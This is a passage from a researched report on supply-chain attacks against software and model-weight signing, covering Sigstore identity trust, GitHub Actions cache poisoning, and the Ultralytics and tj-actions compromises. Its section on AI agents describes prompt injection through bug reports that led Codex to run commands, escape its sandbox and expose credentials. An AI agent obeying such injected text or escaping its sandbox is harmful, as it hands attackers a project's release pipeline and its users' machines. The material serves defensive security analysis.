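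The malicious versions sent the user's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server. PyPI removed the package on 24 May, after an estimated 27,000 downloads of them. PyPI attributes most of the rise in downloads to mirrors, which copy new releases automatically, so probably far fewer people were affected.

node-ipc, a package that lets JavaScript programs exchange data, probably fell in the same way in May 2026. Carta (2026), in *node-ipc Compromised*, traced three malicious versions to one of the package's twelve maintainers, whose account had published nothing for 1,476 days. The maintainer's e-mail domain had belonged to a software company that seems to have closed. Somebody had recently registered it again and set it up to receive mail.

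Carta's firm sells a tool that looks for such accounts, but he calls the takeover a working hypothesis because he had no access to npm's records of password resets. He dates the new registration to 10 March, whereas Ian Ahl of the security company Permiso dates it to 7 May, according to The Hacker News (2026). Socket's *Popular node-ipc npm Package Infected with Credential Stealer* (2026) credits Ahl as the first to publicly identify the likely route.

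npm's 72-hour freeze after a change of e-mail address would not stop such a takeover, because the address on the account stays the same. PyPI looks at the domain instead. Its administrators raised this idea in their report on ctx, while warning that it would mean more support work, and PyPI put it into practice in 2025.

PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) explains that a registrar typically gives the owner up to 45 days to renew an expired domain, then another 30 days to recover it for a higher fee, and releases it 5 days after that. PyPI checks the domains of its users' email addresses every day. When a domain enters the 30-day recovery period, PyPI stops treating email addresses at that domain as verified and sends them no password resets. By August 2025, it had withdrawn verification from more than 1,800 addresses.

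PyPI acknowledges that the check does not detect a domain that changes hands without expiring. It also acknowledges that a stranger who controls the address may have used it to take over accounts on other services, and PyPI sometimes accepts those accounts as proof of identity when someone asks to recover a PyPI account. PyPI also requires a second factor for every account active since the start of 2024, so the new owner of a domain can't get into those accounts with a password reset alone.

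Neither report mentions a keyless signature. The ctx attacker took over an account at a package registry, and the node-ipc attacker probably did too. To sign through Sigstore as the old owner, a stranger would need an account with the old address at one of Sigstore's log-in providers. These providers state that they have verified an address, but not when they did so. A large AI company is unlikely to lose its main domain. The risk is greater with models from individuals and failed start-ups, because people may keep downloading the weights long after anyone has stopped paying for the domain.

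### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

With keyless signing, the publisher doesn't need a long-lived key, but the identity provider still needs its own key to sign ID tokens. The Storm-0558 case of 2023 shows how much access a stolen key of this kind can give, although the case involved access to e-mail, not code signing. The main public account is the report of a government inquiry, the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

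Storm-0558, a hacking group that the US Cyber Safety Review Board associates with the Chinese government, obtained a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign log-in tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed it. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's e-mail service for organisations also accepted tokens signed with this key, so the group could forge a token for almost any mailbox on the service.

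The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including a rogue insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained it.

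The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department had paid for a premium service that logged access to individual mailboxes, and its staff had written their own rule to flag unusual activity. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

### What a similar theft would allow at Fulcio

Since Fulcio trusts any valid token from an approved provider, a thief with a provider's key would not have to break into any publisher's account. Two-factor log-in, code review and protected branches would make no difference. The reach of the theft would depend on whose key it was:

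| Stolen key | Identities the thief could sign as | What the certificate log would show |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's key for Actions tokens | Any workflow in any repository on GitHub | A certificate with the repository, commit and run that the thief had written into the token |
| The key of Dex, Sigstore's log-in service | Anyone who signs through a browser with a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account | A certificate with an e-mail address and a provider |
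| Fulcio's own key | Any identity at any provider | A certificate, if the thief submits it to the log |

A thief with a key from GitHub or Dex would get certificates from Fulcio itself, which would log them as usual. A thief with Fulcio's key could make certificates without contacting Fulcio, but to satisfy any verifier that requires the log's signed promise, the thief would also have to submit the certificates to the log or steal the log's key.

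The entries in Sigstore's log would not look forged. A publisher could compare them with its release schedule. It could also look up the workflow run named in a GitHub certificate, which would not exist on GitHub if the thief had invented the run number. A careful thief would copy the details of a real run, and then only the hash of the signed files would reveal the forgery. An e-mail certificate gives the publisher even less to check. Still, a publisher can read Sigstore's log for free, whereas the State Department had to pay for the log that exposed Storm-0558.

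The thief could keep forging tokens until the provider withdrew the stolen key, after which Fulcio should soon stop accepting tokens signed with it. Microsoft's consumer key, however, was still in use two years after its planned retirement date.

### A flaw in how Fulcio checks providers

Microsoft's second failure was to accept tokens signed with a key meant for a different service. Fulcio has had a flaw in a related check, which decides whether a provider's address is on the approved list. Some providers use many addresses, so Fulcio's operator can approve a pattern that covers them all. Before version 1.8.5, Fulcio accepted an address if any part of it matched the pattern. An attacker could therefore write an address that matched in part but pointed somewhere else.

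According to the advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22772*, attackers could use the flaw to make Fulcio send requests to private services on its own network. They could probe which services existed, but could not see the replies or change anything. The flaw affected every installation that used such patterns, and the only remedy was to upgrade. OSV's *CVE-2026-22772* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 12 January 2026 and rates the flaw medium, at 5.8 out of 10, with no effect on integrity.

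A mistake in this check could have been much worse if it had led Fulcio to accept the attacker's own server as an identity provider, because the attacker could then have vouched for any identity on that server. The advisory doesn't describe this, and even if it had happened, the certificate would presumably have named the attacker's server as the provider, and model_signing would have rejected it for any user who had entered the correct provider.

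### Has anyone used a provider's compromise to sign software?

The closest recent event was a break-in at GitHub in May 2026. According to the security company Sophos, an intruder got into an employee's computer through a malicious Visual Studio Code extension and copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) quotes GitHub's security chief as saying the company had no evidence that customer information stored outside those repositories was affected. Copied source code lets an intruder forge an ID token only if it contains the signing key.

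There appears to be no public report of anyone using a compromise of an entire identity provider to sign software. The Red Hat case shows that one stolen account can be enough to produce valid signatures, at least on packages. The lack of a similar case for providers is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because Storm-0558 was discovered through a log that most of Microsoft's customers did not have. Forged Sigstore certificates would be easier to find, but only for publishers that check Sigstore's log for their own names.

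## Researchers' demonstrations against release workflows

The attacker at Red Hat needed an employee's account to reach the release workflow, but an outsider can sometimes reach one without such an account. Anyone on GitHub can propose a change to a public repository, comment on it or report a bug, and many projects run workflows in response. Since 2023, security researchers have shown several ways to reach a project's releases through such workflows, targeting software packages, websites and development tools. No public demonstration appears to cover a workflow that signs model weights, but on GitHub such a workflow would use the same ID tokens and often the same kind of runner.

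Most of the demonstrations combine three techniques: running an outsider's code with the project's privileges, moving that code from a minor job into the release job, and collecting credentials from the runner's memory.

### Running outsiders' code with the project's privileges

An outsider proposes a change by making a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and opening a pull request from it. Projects usually test the proposal with a workflow that starts on the `pull_request` event. When the proposal comes from a fork, GitHub gives this workflow no secrets and does not let it write to the main repository's cache. Some tasks need more access, such as labelling pull requests or running tests that depend on a private package store, so GitHub also offers the `pull_request_target` event. According to GitHub (2026), a workflow that starts on this event gets the main repository's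 access token, secrets and cache.

These privileges are safe while the workflow runs only the project's own code. If it also fetches and runs the outsider's version, the outsider decides what the job does. Even installing the proposal's dependencies can give the outsider this control, because the proposal can include scripts that run during installation. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub describes it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents.

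Text from an outsider can be as dangerous to a workflow as their code. In *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* (December 2025), the security researcher Adnan Khan described a workflow in Angular, Google's web application framework, that inserted the name of an outsider's branch into a command. Outsiders choose their own branch names, so an attacker could have run a command by writing it into the name. Other workflows pass the text of a bug report to an AI agent that can run commands.

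Since June 2026, GitHub's standard checkout action has by default refused to fetch code from a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow. This does not stop scripts that fetch the code another way, and it does not cover workflows triggered by a comment.

### Moving into the release job through the cache

In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) describes how his scanner kept finding jobs that ran outsiders' code but were restricted to a read-only token and had no secrets. He first counted these as false alarms, but changed his mind because an attacker could use such a job to get into another workflow in the repository if that workflow used the cache.

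The cache saves time by keeping files, usually downloaded dependencies, for later jobs to reuse. Each entry has a key, which a job typically computes from the project's list of dependencies. Cache poisoning exploits this in four steps:

1. The outsider's code runs in a minor job that can write to the cache of the project's main branch.
2. It saves altered files under a key that the release job will look for. The job computes the key itself, and GitHub's server does not check that the key fits the contents.
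3. The release job finds the entry and unpacks it. In the version Khan examined, the cache action did not check which files the entry contained, so an entry that should have held only dependencies could also overwrite a build script.
4. The altered files run with the release job's permissions. If that job can request ID tokens, so can the outsider's code.

GitHub keeps the caches of separate branches apart, but other branches can read the main branch's cache, so an entry planted there can reach almost any workflow. Nobody can edit an existing entry, so the attacker must either get it removed or plant a new one before the project creates its own. Planting one first is often feasible because many projects update their dependencies through automatic pull requests, which reveal the next cache key in advance.

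The read-only token made no difference because its permissions covered the repository but not the cache. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* traces the TanStack attack of May 2026 to this gap. GitHub narrowed the gap the following month. Workflows that outsiders can trigger may now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026).

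### Reading credentials from the runner's memory

The outsider's code needs a cache credential to save an entry of the outsider's choosing. GitHub sends the runner a set of credentials when a job starts, and a supervising program keeps them in memory. Khan found that every job receives the cache credential, even if it never uses the cache. On GitHub's Linux runners, a step can take administrator rights without a password and read the supervising program's memory.

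Code in one step of a job can read the runner's memory and find a secret that the workflow passes only to another step. If the job has permission to request ID tokens, the memory also holds the credential for requesting them. However, a fresh runner holds only one job's credentials, so to read the release job's credentials, an intruder in a test job must first get code into the release job, for instance through the cache.

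Khan also found that the cache credential worked for six hours, even if the job had ended after two minutes. He reported this to GitHub, which replied that it posed no significant risk, since anyone who had stolen the credential could misuse it anyway. Khan disagreed, because the extra hours let an attacker take their time after a single short run that nobody would notice. In November 2024 GitHub began refusing cache entries from jobs that had ended.

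### How far the researchers went

A demonstration can show that a path to a release existed in a named system on a given date, but not how often attackers use such paths. Researchers look for vulnerable projects, often among those that pay for reports, and publish their successes. They also tend to stop before doing any damage, so the last steps of an attack may remain untested.

| Published | Target | Where the researchers tested | Furthest step they carried out |
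|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | PyTorch, an AI library | The live project | Renamed a release and confirmed write access to stored releases |
| May 2024 | Angular | The live project, with Google's permission | Ran their own code in the project's trusted jobs |
| May 2024 | A toy program | Khan's own repository | Published an altered program with a valid attestation |
| December 2024 | A demonstration npm package | Khan's own repository | Published an altered package with valid provenance |
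| October 2025 | cross-fetch and GraphQL-JS, two npm packages | Private copies | Took a dummy npm token from the publishing job |
| November 2026 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | The researchers' own test setup | Read credentials from the runner's memory |

Only the tests on the two projects that Khan built for the purpose completed the last step, producing a valid signature on altered files. The tests on real projects show that the earlier steps were possible in widely used software.

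### PyTorch's build machines

PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building and training AI models. In 2023 the project ran some of its workflows on its own machines, which it did not wipe between jobs. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* reports that, according to Khan's colleague John Stawinski, an outsider with one accepted contribution could run code on such machines without anyone's approval.

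Khan and Stawinski qualified as contributors by correcting a typo. They then opened a pull request whose job left a program running on the build machine, waited for a more trusted job to run there, and took its access token. They used the token to rename a PyTorch release, which showed without causing harm that they could change one. They also obtained credentials for more than 90 of the PyTorch organisation's repositories and for a cloud store that held PyTorch releases.

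The pair reported the problem to Meta's bounty programme in August 2023 and received $5,000, plus 10% for late payment. Earlier that year, another researcher had run code on one of PyTorch's machines and received $10,000 for reporting it, so the project had already had a warning. Wiz's *pytorch github misconfiguration* (2024) dates the public account to 11 January 2024 and lists it as research with responsible disclosure. By then, PyTorch had added further controls.

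The credentials in this case were stored keys and tokens. Keyless signing would have helped little, because an intruder on the machine could have waited for a signing job and then requested an ID token. This risk is especially relevant to AI developers, because training and testing models often requires special hardware, and a project that owns such hardware may prefer to run its jobs there.

### From Angular to altered releases with valid attestations

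The Angular workflow that Khan attacked in March 2024 ran outsiders' code with a read-only token. The only secret it could access belonged to an outside testing service, so the project had little reason to worry about the workflow. Google could not reproduce the reported attack on a copy of the repository and let Khan try it on the real one.

On 9 March he planted cache entries that replaced one of Angular's configuration files, and the project's scheduled jobs began running his code. His version was a few days out of date, which broke Angular's automated builds. He told the developers which entries to delete. Google paid him $1,000, reasoning that the attack could reach only Angular's documentation websites and not its packages. The December 2025 case, which Google has also fixed, again used cache poisoning to get beyond a job with a read-only token and no secrets.

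Khan lists several other projects with the same weakness. One is an add-on from the security company Chainguard that lets users of the infrastructure tool Terraform sign with Sigstore's software. Its release job used an ID token to log in to Google Cloud, where it had access to the project's signing key. An outsider could have moved from a restricted job into the release job and reached that key.

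To show the effect on provenance, Khan wrote a program that should print "Hello, World!" and published two releases of it with signed attestations. Both attestations pointed to the same harmless commit, but the programs printed something else because the release job had restored altered files from the cache. He argues that a project could take every recommended precaution, including fresh runners, required approvals and signed provenance, and still be exposed through an action that turns on caching by default. In 2024 he concluded that no GitHub release build that used the cache could meet SLSA Level 3, which forbids this kind of influence between builds.

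GitHub's change of November 2024 made the original method awkward, so Khan (2024), in *Cacheract*, released a tool that carries out every step while the compromised job is still running. The tool copies itself from one cache entry to another, and Khan expects it could survive in a busy project for months. In Khan's demonstration, a release job published an npm package with an extra file, but the package's entry in Sigstore's log pointed to a commit without that file. By the time Khan released the tool, attackers had already used cache poisoning against the AI library Ultralytics.

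In the Red Hat case, the provenance named a strange branch, so a strict rule about branches would have caught it. Khan's altered releases came from the right workflow and the right commit, so they would have passed a rule about either. To find the change, a user would have had to examine the finished program or rebuild it from source and compare the results.

A workflow that signs model weights could be open to the same attack if it restored its Python packages from a shared cache. The publisher could still detect altered weights by comparing their hashes with those recorded at the end of training, as long as it did this outside the compromised job.

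### Two npm packages with 36 million weekly installs

Khan later worked with the researcher Roni Carta, whose company sells Depi, a platform that traces a program's dependencies to the repositories and workflows that produce them. They combined Depi with Khan's tool for finding exploitable workflows and searched projects covered by thousands of bug bounty programmes. Carta (2025) describes two of the results in *We Hacked the npm Supply Chain of 36 Million Weekly Installs*.

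The first demonstration involved cross-fetch, a small library for requesting data over the web, with more than 20 million downloads a week. Its workflow for testing pull requests ran on the `pull_request_target` trigger, fetched the outsider's code and installed that code's dependencies. The release workflow used the same cache keys, so an outsider could plant a cache entry through a pull request and wait for the maintainer's next release to use it.

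GraphQL-JS, the reference software for a widely used data query language, had taken more care to separate building from publishing. Anyone who opened a pull request could comment to ask a bot to publish a trial version on npm. One job built the outsider's code, and another published the result without running any of it. But the publishing job restored the shared cache, which the build job could poison. The publishing job also ran in a deployment environment that could have required approval, but GraphQL-JS had set no approval rules for it.

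The researchers reported the two problems in March and May 2025. They tested both attacks on private copies of the repositories with dummy tokens, which proved that the workflows were exploitable and left both packages untouched. The 36 million installs indicate how far a malicious release could have spread. Carta gives no rate of vulnerable projects among those searched, and two striking cases from a very large search are not enough to estimate one.

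Both attacks targeted a stored npm token, but trusted publishing would not have stopped them because the planted code ran inside the publishing job. For these two projects, keeping the cache out of that job would have mattered more than the choice of credential.

### AI agents as the way in

Some projects now use AI agents to sort bug reports or review proposed changes. These agents have to read text from outsiders, who can include instructions for the agent in it. This is known as prompt injection. On 1 June 2026, RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* described a flaw in the GitHub action for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A single bug report could have compromised any repository that used the agent's workflow, including Anthropic's own. According to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*, an attacker could get past the action's permission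 check with a bot account and then steal ID tokens by prompt injection. Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days. RyotaK notes that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations he describes, but this does not show how common such attacks are.

The most ambitious demonstration targeted Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, whose npm package has millions of downloads a month. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes it and was published on 11 November with OpenAI's consent. Worty and Madder, pseudonymous researchers at Depi, began with a finding from Depi's platform. OpenAI's repository had a workflow that gave the text of each new bug report to Codex and asked it to suggest labels. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow by filing a report.

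In their test setup, the researchers wrote a report that made Codex run commands of their choice. They then escaped the agent's sandbox and read a repository credential and a cache credential from the runner's memory. The workflow had not passed either credential to the agent.

Worty and Madder write that the flaw let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline" for the official package. But Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a report on a Russian security news site, notes that they did not show they could publish a malicious version. They had planned to poison the cache of a more privileged build job, use that to reach a job that could request an ID token, and upload an altered package through trusted publishing. They had also tested the sandbox escape under looser settings than those in OpenAI's public configuration, and GitHub's June change to the cache may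 have blocked the next step, depending on the workflow's permissions.

After receiving the vulnerability report, OpenAI redesigned the job to send the bug report to a model that has no tools for running commands, so a successful prompt injection should at worst produce a wrong label. OpenAI initially paid $1,000 for the vulnerability report through the bounty platform Bugcrowd and was still deciding on the final amount when Antipov wrote. He found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the official package.

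## The Ultralytics compromise of December 2024

In December 2024 an attacker used the technique that Khan had described, an outsider's pull request followed by a poisoned cache, against Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO family of vision models. The company publishes a Python package for training and running the models, which had almost 60 million downloads, according to the security company ReversingLabs. The attacker published four malicious versions of the package between 4 and 7 December. Two came from the project's real release workflow and carried genuine attestations, while the other two had no attestations.

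Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* describes the case as one of the first publicly known in which a malicious outsider altered a release through a project's CI pipeline. Researchers had carried out most earlier compromises of this kind.

### From a branch name to a malicious release

The attacker got in through an action that Ultralytics had written for its own repositories. The action inserted the name of a contributor's branch into a command, as did the Angular workflow that Khan attacked a year later, so an outsider could run a command by putting it in the branch name. A workflow for formatting contributors' code called the action and ran on `pull_request_target`, which gave the outsider's command the project's privileges. Khan had reported a flaw of this kind to Ultralytics on 14 August 2024. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*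 (2024), the company released a fix the same day and reintroduced the flaw ten days later.

Snyk's timeline, which agrees with PyPI's own records for the first two releases, runs as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December, 22:28 | An account called jiwuwgknvm begins testing the attack |
| 4 December, 19:33 and 19:57 | An account called openimbot opens two pull requests with commands in their branch names |
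| 4 December, 20:51 | Release of 8.3.41 on PyPI |
| 4 December, 23:46 | First known complaint, from a user of Google Colab |
| 5 December, 09:15 | Removal of 8.3.41, after about 12 hours |
| 5 December, 12:47 | Release of 8.3.42, meant as the fix |
| 5 December, 13:47 | Removal of 8.3.42, after one hour |
| 7 December, 01:41 | Release of 8.3.45 |
| 7 December, 02:27 | Release of 8.3.46 |
| 7 December, 04:00 | Khan announces that both new versions are malicious |
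| 7 December, 10:08 and 10:09 | Removal of 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, after about 8 hours |

The branch names contained commands that made the runner fetch a script and run it. The attacker later deleted the script, but GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets, found a copy in its archive. The script was Khan's published proof of concept for stealing the cache credential. GitGuardian believes the attacker never used the second pull request, because the script it pointed to seems never to have reached GitHub. GitGuardian dates the first pull request to 19:57, about 25 minutes later than Snyk does, but this doesn't change the order of events.

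*Hunting for GitHub Actions bugs with zizmor*, by the engineer William Woodruff (2025), lists what the attacker took: the job's GitHub token, an access token for the project's bot account, the cache credential, and an old PyPI upload token the project no longer used. Woodruff was working at the time for Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build PyPI's trusted publishing and attestations, and he had also asked Sigstore to record deployment environments. Wiz blames a different workflow, which built the documentation and ran on the ordinary `pull_request` event. Woodruff's account is more convincing, because GitHub withholds secrets from workflows run on that event when the pull request comes from a fork.

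The attacker used the cache credential to plant altered files where the release job would look for its Python dependencies. The release workflow still allowed only Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, to publish. Someone using the bot account, who Woodruff presumes was the attacker, removed that restriction and pushed a commit, which started a release. The job restored the poisoned cache, built a package containing malware, and published it as version 8.3.41. The malware never appeared in the project's source code on GitHub.

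Jocher himself started the release of 8.3.42 the next day. Users were supposed to upgrade to this version, but it contained the same malware, so the poisoned cache was presumably still in place. ReversingLabs writes that the maintainers had not properly located the compromise. Ultralytics published a clean version, 8.3.43, later that day.

Version 8.3.42 is a hard case for any system that relies on identity, because the attacker didn't need to impersonate anyone at that point. Jocher, who was in charge, chose to publish the release and used the right workflow, so a rule requiring his approval would have made no difference.

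### What the malware did and how users noticed

*Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024), a HiddenLayer report, examines the code in all four versions. In the first two, the malware ran when a user's program created a YOLO model. It checked the operating system and processor, downloaded a Monero cryptocurrency miner, started it in the background and deleted the downloaded file.

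This made the malware easy to miss in a quick test. In *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) ran version 8.3.41 in a sandbox and compared it with the clean 8.3.40. The malicious version contacted a new network address and started a new process when their test program created a model, but did neither when the program only imported the library.

Less than three hours after the release of 8.3.41, a user of Google Colab, which runs people's code on Google's machines, reported that Google had blocked their account for mining. At 05:34 the next morning, someone told Ultralytics that the package on PyPI did not match the source on GitHub. A minute later, a user reported mining to the developers of ComfyUI Impact Pack, an image-generation add-on that depends on Ultralytics. Another user then complained that their processor was running at 100%. Wiz credits the ComfyUI project with the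 first alert, but Snyk's timeline puts the Colab complaint almost six hours earlier.

The attacker changed the malware for the second phase. In version 8.3.45, it ran as soon as a program imported the library and sent the machine's environment variables and a list of files to an outside address. Version 8.3.46, released 45 minutes later, went back to mining, but only on Linux. Schulz and colleagues think the attacker used 8.3.45 to survey the machines before choosing a target.

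That survey is the best evidence of how many machines the attack reached. The attacker collected the data through the free version of a public web service, which stored only the first 100 requests sent to each address. HiddenLayer's researchers were able to read them:

- The address for Linux machines reached its limit in 43 seconds, and the one for macOS in 70 seconds.
- Each run of the malware sent two requests, so the two addresses recorded about 100 runs in roughly a minute and a half.
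- The surviving requests came from at most 34 internet addresses, and nearly half of them came from GitHub Actions jobs.

The 100 runs therefore don't amount to 100 victims. Many were automated jobs that had picked up the newest version within minutes of its release. Schulz and colleagues warn that the rate would not have stayed constant, and they have no similar data for 8.3.41, which was available the longest. The 60 million downloads cited in coverage of the attack span the package's whole history, and Wiz's finding that Ultralytics is present in 10% of cloud environments covers all versions, not just the compromised ones. There appears to be no published count of infected machines.

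### How investigators told the two phases apart

PyPI had introduced attestations on 14 November 2024 (PyPI, 2024), less than three weeks before the attack. Sigstore explained at the time that projects using trusted publishing with the standard GitHub action produced attestations by default. Ultralytics used both, so its workflow automatically signed the malicious packages.

| | 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 |
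|---|---|---|
| How the malware got in | Through the poisoned cache, during the build | The attacker added it before uploading |
| Permission to upload | Trusted publishing, from the real workflow | An old PyPI token |
| Attestation | Valid, and naming the real workflow | None |
| Public record of the signing | Entries in Sigstore's log | None |
| Activity in the GitHub repository | A run of the release workflow | None that matched the release |
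| A rule requiring the project's usual attestation | Accepts both | Rejects both |

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* explains how this difference helped investigators. The log and the attestations showed that the release workflow had published the first two versions, which ruled out a stolen upload token. The malware therefore had to be in the source code or have entered during the build. Users had already found that the source did not contain it, so investigators focused on the build and found the poisoned cache. Woodruff adds that the attestations gave a signed time and an exact commit, which supported this explanation.

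Investigators could tell that the second phase was different because versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched nothing in the repository. Someone had uploaded the files directly, but the missing attestations could not show which credential the attacker had used. HiddenLayer thought the attacker might control Jocher's PyPI account, whereas PyPI identified the credential as an API token that the project had never revoked.

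The token was probably left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. After the first phase, the company fixed the flaw in its action but left the token active. The attacker used it about 36 hours after the removal of 8.3.42. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) quotes Khan as saying he was "shocked" that the company had not immediately replaced all its secrets. Trusted publishing limits the damage from a stolen token only if the project also deletes its old tokens.

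Other projects have kept such tokens too. The Shai-Hulud campaign, which mainly targeted npm, exposed several long-lived PyPI tokens that were still valid. PyPI revoked them in November 2025 and found no sign of misuse (PyPI, 2025). In 2026, attackers used an exposed token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and of Telnyx's package (PyPI, 2026). Both projects have since adopted trusted publishing.

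### What an attestation check would have caught

In December 2024, attestations helped investigators but did little for people installing packages, because installation tools did not yet check for them. PyPI expected attacks like the second phase to become less effective once tools recorded the provenance to expect from each project.

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests a rule of this kind on past attacks. The rule refuses a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of any earlier release. It flags both 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The test leaves out 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 because they came through the project's own workflow, and the rule isn't designed to catch such releases. A simpler version, which compares each release only with the one before, catches 8.3.45 but misses 8.3.46, because 8.3.45 had already appeared without an attestation.

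Either version depends on the project having published attestations before. Gooding reports that, at the time of the attack, only about 9% of the 360 most-downloaded packages had attestations for their latest release. A user who required attestations for every package could not have used most of PyPI.

Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out all four malicious versions, since none stayed available for 24 hours. This would have required no signatures, but it would have worked only because other people installed the package first and reported problems.

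### Did the attacker bypass provenance signing?

After the attack, Jocher published an advisory saying that an apparently sophisticated attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". Woodruff disputed both claims. He wrote that the signing step had run normally and that PyPI had correctly verified the attestations it produced. He also thought the attack was mostly unsophisticated, because the attacker had used a ready-made script, researchers had documented this kind of injection since at least 2021, and the same action had contained the same type of flaw a few months earlier. PyPI also replied that the attacker had not exploited any security flaw in PyPI.

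Woodruff and PyPI had helped build the system and had a stake in its reputation, but the evidence supports them. The attestations for the first two versions were public and valid. The weakness was in Ultralytics' own workflows, although Jocher's wording suggests it was in the signing system. The company could have prevented the first phase by keeping its August fix, and the second by deleting a token.

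ReversingLabs calls the route into the build more sophisticated than taking over a maintainer's account, and Woodruff, in a later talk, also ranks the cache poisoning above the use of an old token. That comparison is fair, but the attack wasn't hard to carry out, because Khan had already published the difficult part.

In the second phase, the attacker bypassed the signing workflow, and PyPI accepted the files. PyPI was working as designed, since it lets projects use tokens alongside trusted publishing, which some platforms don't support. But this design let a forgotten token undo its benefit, so PyPI opened a proposal to revoke tokens that go unused while a project uses trusted publishing. *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) reports that contributors were still discussing how long a token would have to be idle before being revoked.

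PyPI also proposed warning projects that use a GitHub deployment environment but haven't configured PyPI to require it. Investigators noticed this gap at Ultralytics, although it made no difference to the attack.

### Did the attacker alter any model weights?

During the incident, a user pointed out that scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models as malicious. The warning was plausible because the models were stored in Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. Schulz and colleagues traced it to `getattr`, a Python function that malicious files sometimes use. These models used it for an ordinary purpose, to fetch part of the code for the network's detection layer. The researchers were confident that the warnings were false alarms and found no indication that the attacker had used a malicious model. Their report is strong evidence about the flagged files but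 weaker evidence about the other models, because it doesn't describe comparing every model that Ultralytics had published with an earlier copy.

Signed weights would not have protected users from this attack, because a signature on the weights does not cover the software that loads them. The malware in the first two compromised versions was in the code that creates a model, so a user could have verified an untouched set of weights and still started the miner by opening it with the library.

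The first phase is still relevant to signed weights because an outsider got malicious files signed under a well-known AI project's own workflow identity. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether altering weights would have been as easy. The attacker changed the Ultralytics package while the release job was building it. A job that only signs finished weights doesn't build anything, so an attacker would need another way in, such as tampering with the signing tool's cached packages.

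Backdoored model weights might not be discovered as quickly as the Ultralytics malware. Users found the malware within hours because it overloaded their processors, got their accounts blocked and did not match the public source code. Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had installed only a miner. Weights with a hidden backdoor would use no more processing power than clean ones, and there is no readable source to compare them with. If such weights came from the publisher's workflow with a valid signature, users might have no reason to complain.

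## The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 and later attacks through shared actions

The faulty action at Ultralytics was the company's own, but most projects also use actions written by strangers. An attacker who can alter one of these can run code in every project that relies on it. In March 2025 an attacker altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files affected by a code change. More than 23,000 repositories used it.

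### Why a shared action is a way in

An action has the permissions of the job that calls it, including any permission to request ID tokens.

A workflow usually refers to an action by name and version tag, such as `v1`, and GitHub looks up the commit that the tag points to each time the workflow runs. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to another commit, and every workflow that uses the tag will then run different code, even though nothing in the workflow's own repository has changed. Maintainers move tags mainly to deliver fixes without asking thousands of users to edit their files. A cautious user can name a fixed commit instead of a tag.

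Actions also call other actions, so a project may have carefully reviewed the action it uses and still know nothing about the people who maintain the ones that action calls.

### From SpotBugs to tj-actions

The attacker reached tj-actions through two other open-source projects: SpotBugs, which looks for errors in Java programs, and reviewdog, which provides tools for code review. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack back to a pull request in December 2024.

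| Time (UTC) | Where the attacker's code ran | How it got there | What it stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024, 02:39 | A workflow in `spotbugs/sonar-findbugs` | A pull request altered a build script, and the workflow ran on `pull_request_target` | A SpotBugs maintainer's access token |
| 11 March 2025, 10:52 | A new workflow in `spotbugs/spotbugs` | The attacker used the first token to invite a throwaway account, which pushed a branch | A reviewdog maintainer's access token |
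| 11 March, 18:42 to 20:31 | A workflow in `tj-actions/changed-files` | The attacker used the second token to move the `v1` tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` | The access token of the tj-actions bot account |
| 14 March, 15:10 | A workflow in `coinbase/agentkit` | The attacker used the third token to plant code in `changed-files` | A GitHub token with write access to `agentkit` |
| 14 March, 16:57, to 15 March | Any job that called `changed-files` by a tag | The attacker moved all of the action's tags | Whatever secrets the job held |

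The first three thefts were of personal access tokens, which let a program act on GitHub as the user who created them. Such a token often works on every project its owner helps run. The SpotBugs maintainer had put their token into a workflow eight days before it was stolen, to get around a technical problem. The reviewdog maintainer also worked on SpotBugs, which stored their token among its secrets, so breaking into SpotBugs gave the attackers access to reviewdog too.

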